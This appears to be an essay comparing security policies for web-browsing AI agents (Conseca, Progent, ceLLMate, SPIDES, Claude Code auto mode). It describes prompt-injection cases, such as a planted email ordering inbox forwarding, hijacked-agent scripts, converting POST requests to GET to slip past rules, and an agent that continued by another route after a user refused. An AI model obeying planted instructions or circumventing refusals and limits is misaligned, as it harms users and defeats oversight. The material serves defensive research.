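Nobody can write a policy by hand for every task a user might request. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) therefore presents Conseca, a system in which a language model writes the policies. The model receives the user's request and some information that the developer trusts, such as email addresses and file names, but not the text of emails, which a stranger may have written. If Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, the model may write a rule that permits sending only from Alice, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line. Ordinary code then checks each action against the rule.

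Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 file and email tasks. On average, the agent completed 14.0 of them without any policy, 12.2 under a fixed rule that forbade only deletion, and 12.0 under Conseca. It completed none under a rule that blocked every change, but this is weak evidence against read-only rules because all 20 tasks required a change. Conseca's average loss of two tasks is more informative. It came partly from policies that blocked steps the task didn't strictly need, such as creating an empty file before filling it. The simple agent got stuck when these steps were blocked.

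The security test used one planted email that told the agent to forward all messages about urgent security problems. Without a policy, the agent obeyed even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had told the agent to do whatever urgent emails asked. One planted email is limited evidence, and Tsai and Bagdasarian call their results preliminary.

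Conseca fixes the policy before the agent starts, which is awkward when the agent learns what the task involves only as it works. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the policy permits only a search for that email. To complete the list, the agent must summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so it needs more permissions. But one of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which also looks like a reason for more permissions.

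Progent has a model propose each change to the policy and a solver, a program that settles questions of logic, compare the new version with the old. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P permits. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that P′ permits nothing that P didn't. Anything wider needs approval. An attacker who fools the model can therefore get it to request a new permission but can't get the permission silently.

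Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and ASB, two collections of simulated tasks with planted instructions. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the share dropped from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that the agent did its tasks about as well as before. In these tests, software approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a careful person reviewed the requests on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the policy changes needed review.

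These are good results, but the AgentDojo test did not cover the hardest part of the web, which is telling which tools are read-only. Shi and colleagues let the agent use "non-sensitive, read-only tools" at any time. In a simulated bank or mailbox, the developer knows which tools those are. On the live web, "visit page" would probably have been classed as one of them.

### ceLLMate and SPIDES

Per-action rules are harder to write for agents that use a browser, because these agents mostly click and type, and a click at the same spot can open an email or delete it. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead checks the HTTP requests that clicks produce. Each site publishes an "agent sitemap" that describes what its requests mean. In the paper's Amazon example, a GET to one address means "view cart" and a POST to another means "place order". The site or another trusted party also writes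 a set of policies, such as one that permits an order only up to a chosen amount. A model picks the policies the user's task requires, and the user confirms them.

With a limit of $50 per order, the agent could still spend $98 by placing two orders of $49. To prevent this, ceLLMate can count requests and permit only one order. Neither a GET-only rule nor a read-only label can do that.

Three models chose the right policies for at least 94% of tasks in each of the three categories tested: shopping, travel and software hosting. To test the blocking, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent on GitLab, a site for storing software. The scripts tried actions such as deleting projects and stealing access keys. ceLLMate stopped all 12, but the policy in force forbade every one of those actions. ceLLMate doesn't check the content of comments that a policy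 lets an agent post on GitLab. Meng and colleagues also don't report how many ordinary tasks failed because of a policy.

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, add a record of where information came from. They build on CaMeL and similar systems, in which the model that plans the actions doesn't see untrusted text. On a shop's page, SPIDES replaces a customer's review with a placeholder such as "[var_2]". If the agent asks to see the review, SPIDES treats everything the agent does afterwards as possibly influenced by the reviewer. Two conditions then decide most actions:

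- T holds if no untrusted text can have influenced the action.
- F holds if the receiving site is allowed to have all the information in the request.

On a site where the user may have an account, SPIDES requires T before the agent clicks or opens a page. On other sites, T or F is enough. If the required condition fails, SPIDES asks the user. This is stricter than a GET-only rule in one way, because it treats opening a page as an action that could use the authority of the user's account.

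Zverev and colleagues built 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. As a worst case, they let the attacker choose a model's output whenever the model had seen untrusted text. No attack succeeded. Depending on the model, agents completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the ordinary tasks and needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. A simpler system called SOPGuard, which requires approval only when data moves from one site to another, needed 0.22 approvals but let through between 53.2% and 73.2% of the attacks. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026), which introduced SOPGuard, found no measurable loss of completed tasks, so SOPGuard seems to interfere little with ordinary tasks but to be weak against this attacker.

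The zero attack rate for SPIDES depends on correct labels for every part of every page and on a user who always answers correctly. It also covers only attacks by outsiders. Suppose an agent decides by itself to save public information on DseWiki. The user has no account there and the information isn't secret, so F holds and SPIDES allows the request. Conseca also assumes an agent that makes mistakes but means well. As far as anyone knows, no attacker directed the agents that edited the German wiki, so the low attack rates in these papers are only indirect evidence about such cases.

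### Eight requests and five rules

The comparison requires a protected state P, which includes the text of websites, the user's accounts and subscriptions, other people's money, a small site's ability to serve its readers, and what outside servers have on record about the user's private life. P excludes ordinary log lines and single additions to a visit counter. The user has asked the agent to look things up and hasn't agreed to any change or to the release of any private detail.

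Under this P, three of the eight requests should go through: the article, the page with a visit counter and the statistics query. The small site example needs an extra assumption, because many servers can easily handle a thousand requests in an hour. If this one takes three seconds to build each page, a thousand requests keep it busy for 50 minutes of the hour, and human readers have to wait.

The rules work as follows:

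- The GET-only rule allows every GET and refuses every POST.
- The list of permitted sites includes the newspaper, the town with the flood page, a health site that the agent wants to search, the wiki, the statistics office and the small site. It leaves out the advertising company and the company that sends the newsletter.
- The address check is OpenAI's, built into a tool that sends only GET requests. OpenAI's crawler has recorded the advertising link and every page of the small site, and the agent looks elsewhere if an address fails.
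- The store of copies contains the same pages that the crawler has recorded.
- The per-action policy consists of the example rules in the first table and has no information from the sites.

| Request | Should it go through? | GET-only | Permitted sites | Address check | Stored copies | Per-action policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public article | Yes | Allows | Allows | Allows | Copy | Allows |
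| Page with a visit counter | Yes | Allows | Allows | Allows | Copy | Allows |
| Search containing a private detail | No | Allows (wrong) | Allows (wrong) | Refuses | No copy | Asks |
| Paid advertising link | No | Allows (wrong) | Refuses | Allows (wrong) | Copy, no charge | Refuses |
| Unsubscribe link that acts at once | No | Allows (wrong) | Refuses | Refuses | No copy | Asks |
| Wiki address that edits the page | No | Allows (wrong) | Allows (wrong) | Refuses | No copy | Refuses |
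| Statistics query sent by POST | Yes | Refuses (wrong) | Allows | Refuses (wrong) | No copy (wrong) | Asks |
| Thousandth request in an hour to one small site | No | Allows (wrong) | Allows (wrong) | Allows (wrong) | Copy, no load | Refuses |
| **Wrong permissions** | | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Wrong refusals** | | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Questions to the user** | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The GET-only rule does worst, allowing at least one request it should block and blocking at least one it should allow. Stored copies do very well, since even the thousandth lookup puts no load on the small site.

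Some of these counts depend on details of the examples. If the advertising company puts a new code in each link, the crawler can't have recorded it, and the address check wrongly allows one request instead of two. A list that contained only the newspaper would wrongly allow none, but it would refuse the flood page and the statistics query. The counts also treat all eight requests as equally common, though most of what an agent fetches probably resembles the first two rows. If 980 of an agent's 1,000 requests are for ordinary pages and the store lacks a tenth of them, there will be 98 wrong refusals, which the table doesn't reflect.

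The zeros for the per-action policy make it look better than it is. Its rules suit exactly these eight requests, and an agent that wrote a few keywords to the wiki instead of whole sentences might get past them. The policy also leaves three decisions to the user. If the user approves all three, the private search and the unsubscribe link get through, which raises the count of wrong permissions to two, the same as for the address check, while refusing all three blocks the statistics query.

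### Effects that only the site knows

The policy asked about the statistics query because the POST's effect was unclear. Zverev and colleagues make the same point about clicks, whose effects depend on the page's scripts and the site's server.

More data about websites helps only if it covers the right cases. *WebGuard* (2025) collects actions on 193 websites, with risk levels that people assigned, for training software that guards web agents. It defines a "safe" action as one with only trivial effects that don't change state, and its examples include clicking links to move between pages. Most links fit that description, but a guard that learned from these examples could easily open "See your shifts", or the link that approved a colleague's request as soon as a mail scanner fetched it.

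On many popular sites, a request's HTTP method is also a poor guide to its effect. Golinelli, Hannachi and Crispo (2026), in *When POST Becomes GET*, visited the 10,000 most popular sites without logging in and recorded 21,280 POST requests. They automatically classified 5,104 of these (24.0%) as searching or filtering. The true share is probably lower, since their crawler avoided anything that looked like a harmful change. Still, a GET-only rule would block all 5,104, so the statistics query in the table isn't a rare exception.

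They then moved the contents of each POST into the address and sent it again as a GET. On 407 sites, or 4.1%, at least one request got an equivalent response. An agent under a GET-only rule could sometimes use this to run a search that the rule would otherwise block. It might also be able to write data, although an equivalent response doesn't prove that anything changed on the server. On two sites, the server rejected a POST with an invalid security token but accepted the same request as a GET, which suggests that some developers protect only the method they expect people to use.

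The site could supply the missing knowledge. ceLLMate's sitemap does this, and *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file, agent-permissions.json, in which a site states its rules for agents. The proposal does not prescribe enforcement, partly because small sites couldn't bear the cost of a strict system. With such a file, the statistics office could declare that its POST address only answers queries, so the agent wouldn't have to ask.

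This would help a lot on large, well-run sites, but much less on the sites that caused the trouble in earlier sections. A developer who describes every request correctly has probably also made sure that a GET doesn't delete anything, while the operator of DseWiki seems unlikely to maintain an agent sitemap. On neglected sites, a policy has to refuse or ask whenever an address looks unusual, and it will sometimes be wrong.

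### Rules that a model gets wrong

Conseca and Progent both depend on a model to turn a user's wishes into exact rules. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) found that a model writing such rules in a single attempt got 62.5% of the prohibitions wrong. Often it wrote that access was off by default but added no rule prohibiting the action. It also left out the ownership condition in 60% of the policies that needed one. Without that condition, a permission meant for one patient's assigned nurse can apply to every nurse.

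The 94% in the ceLLMate test seems hard to reconcile with that because it comes from a different task. Meng and colleagues had models choose from policies that people had already written, which they argue is much easier than writing rules from scratch. That seems right, though models sometimes choose wrongly too. When asked to put a sofa under $300 on a wishlist, one model selected the permission for adding items to a shopping cart.

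Another remedy is to let the model propose rules but not approve them. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts rules from descriptions of the tools, records of ordinary tasks and attacks that got through. A solver then checks the rules against fixed security requirements, and they take effect only if it finds no violation. Like Progent's comparison of old and new policies, this catches a rule that breaks a written requirement, but not a mistake in the requirement itself. For example, if the first policy already permits "visit page" for every address, each later version can be narrower and still permit the wiki edit.

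People also make mistakes when writing rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes writing Progent's policies by hand as error-prone, and Progent's guarantees depend on those policies being correct and complete. So a model's errors are a better reason to check its rules and prefer ready-made ones than to go back to writing every rule by hand.

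A rule can be correct for each action and still miss harm that builds up over many actions. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that sending one email is harmless but flooding an inbox isn't. Conseca checks each action independently of earlier ones, so if it allowed the first request to the small site, it would also allow the thousandth. A request counter easily fixes this case, provided it covers all of a company's agents together.

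### Approval by habit

The best measurements of how people answer permission prompts come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of its prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

Anthropic also reports an experiment on whether people refuse dangerous commands when asked for permission. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through, the software replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a model that sorts commands into safe and risky, blocked 937 of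 the same commands, or 89%.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it was about to make the classifier the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, and people may be more careful with their own files. But smaller studies point the same way. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the effect.

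If users caught bad web requests at the testers' rate, they would wrongly allow about 1.7 of the two harmful requests in the table that they are asked about (2 × 0.864), so "ask the user" would be little better than "allow".

Users do, however, reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents to them. Some of those rejections will be about taste rather than safety, but the figure suggests that people read a question if it comes rarely and gives them enough to think about. For the private search, a useful prompt would show the exact detail to be sent and the site that would receive it. A prompt that read "Allow this request?" above a long address would be much worse.

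When a user refuses a request, the policy should also block other ways of achieving the same effect. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests, after which the agent continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. If a user refuses to let the agent enter their diagnosis in a health site's search box, the agent shouldn't be able to enter it in a search engine either.

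Anthropic's approach is to ask people much less often. In auto mode, the classifier allows or blocks actions, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This leaves some of the hardest cases to the people who caught 13.6%. But it is unusual for an agent to be blocked three times, and a user who rarely sees a prompt may pay more attention when one appears.

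### A coarse limit with finer rules inside it

A developer can combine rules from different columns of the table. If a request must pass two rules, it is wrongly allowed only when both rules make that mistake, but a wrong refusal by either rule is enough to block it.

When the list of permitted sites and the address check are used together, the list stops the advertising link, and the address check stops the private search and the wiki edit. Only the thousandth request is still wrongly allowed, and a limit of 100 requests an hour stops it. Together, these three crude rules wrongly allow no requests and wrongly refuse one. This is the same score as stored copies, but the agent gets live pages. The rules don't need a model to judge anything or a user to answer questions.

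The remaining mistake is blocking the statistics query. Once somebody has checked what a POST to the statistics office's query address does, a narrow exception within the outer limit can allow POST requests to that address only. The exception should also check the request body, because the agent could put private details there, just as it could in an address.

Progent supports layers of this kind. An organisation can write a fixed general policy, and no rule that a model later writes for a task can allow what that policy forbids. But if the general policy explicitly allows a tool, Progent allows it without checking the rules for the task. A developer who puts "allow all read-only tools" in the general policy, as Shi and colleagues did in their AgentDojo test, disables the task rules for every page the agent visits, so a general policy for web access should consist of prohibitions.

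A second layer of protection helps less if it tends to miss the same things as the first. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, but only six, or about 5%, of the 116 that the classifier missed. If the two kinds of mistake had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of those. The commands the classifier missed apparently looked harmless to people too. A network limit and a classifier should overlap less in what they miss, because a cap on requests doesn't depend on how harmless a request looks.

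The outer limit also has to be configured correctly. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that approving everything inside a sandbox limits the danger only if the sandbox is configured correctly, and OpenAI's offline environment failed because a name-lookup setting was wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, since each new capability needs its own configuration. These problems are reasons to keep the outer limit short enough for a person to read and test, and a list of sites, a ban on cookies and an hourly cap fit on a page.

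Anthropic's auto mode has a different kind of firm limit, under which the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party. To send them anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This limit is more flexible than a network filter because the classifier can distinguish a company's private code repository from a public one. But the classifier can fail to recognise a secret. If an agent only looks things up and doesn't need the user's secrets, it is safer to keep them out of its reach.
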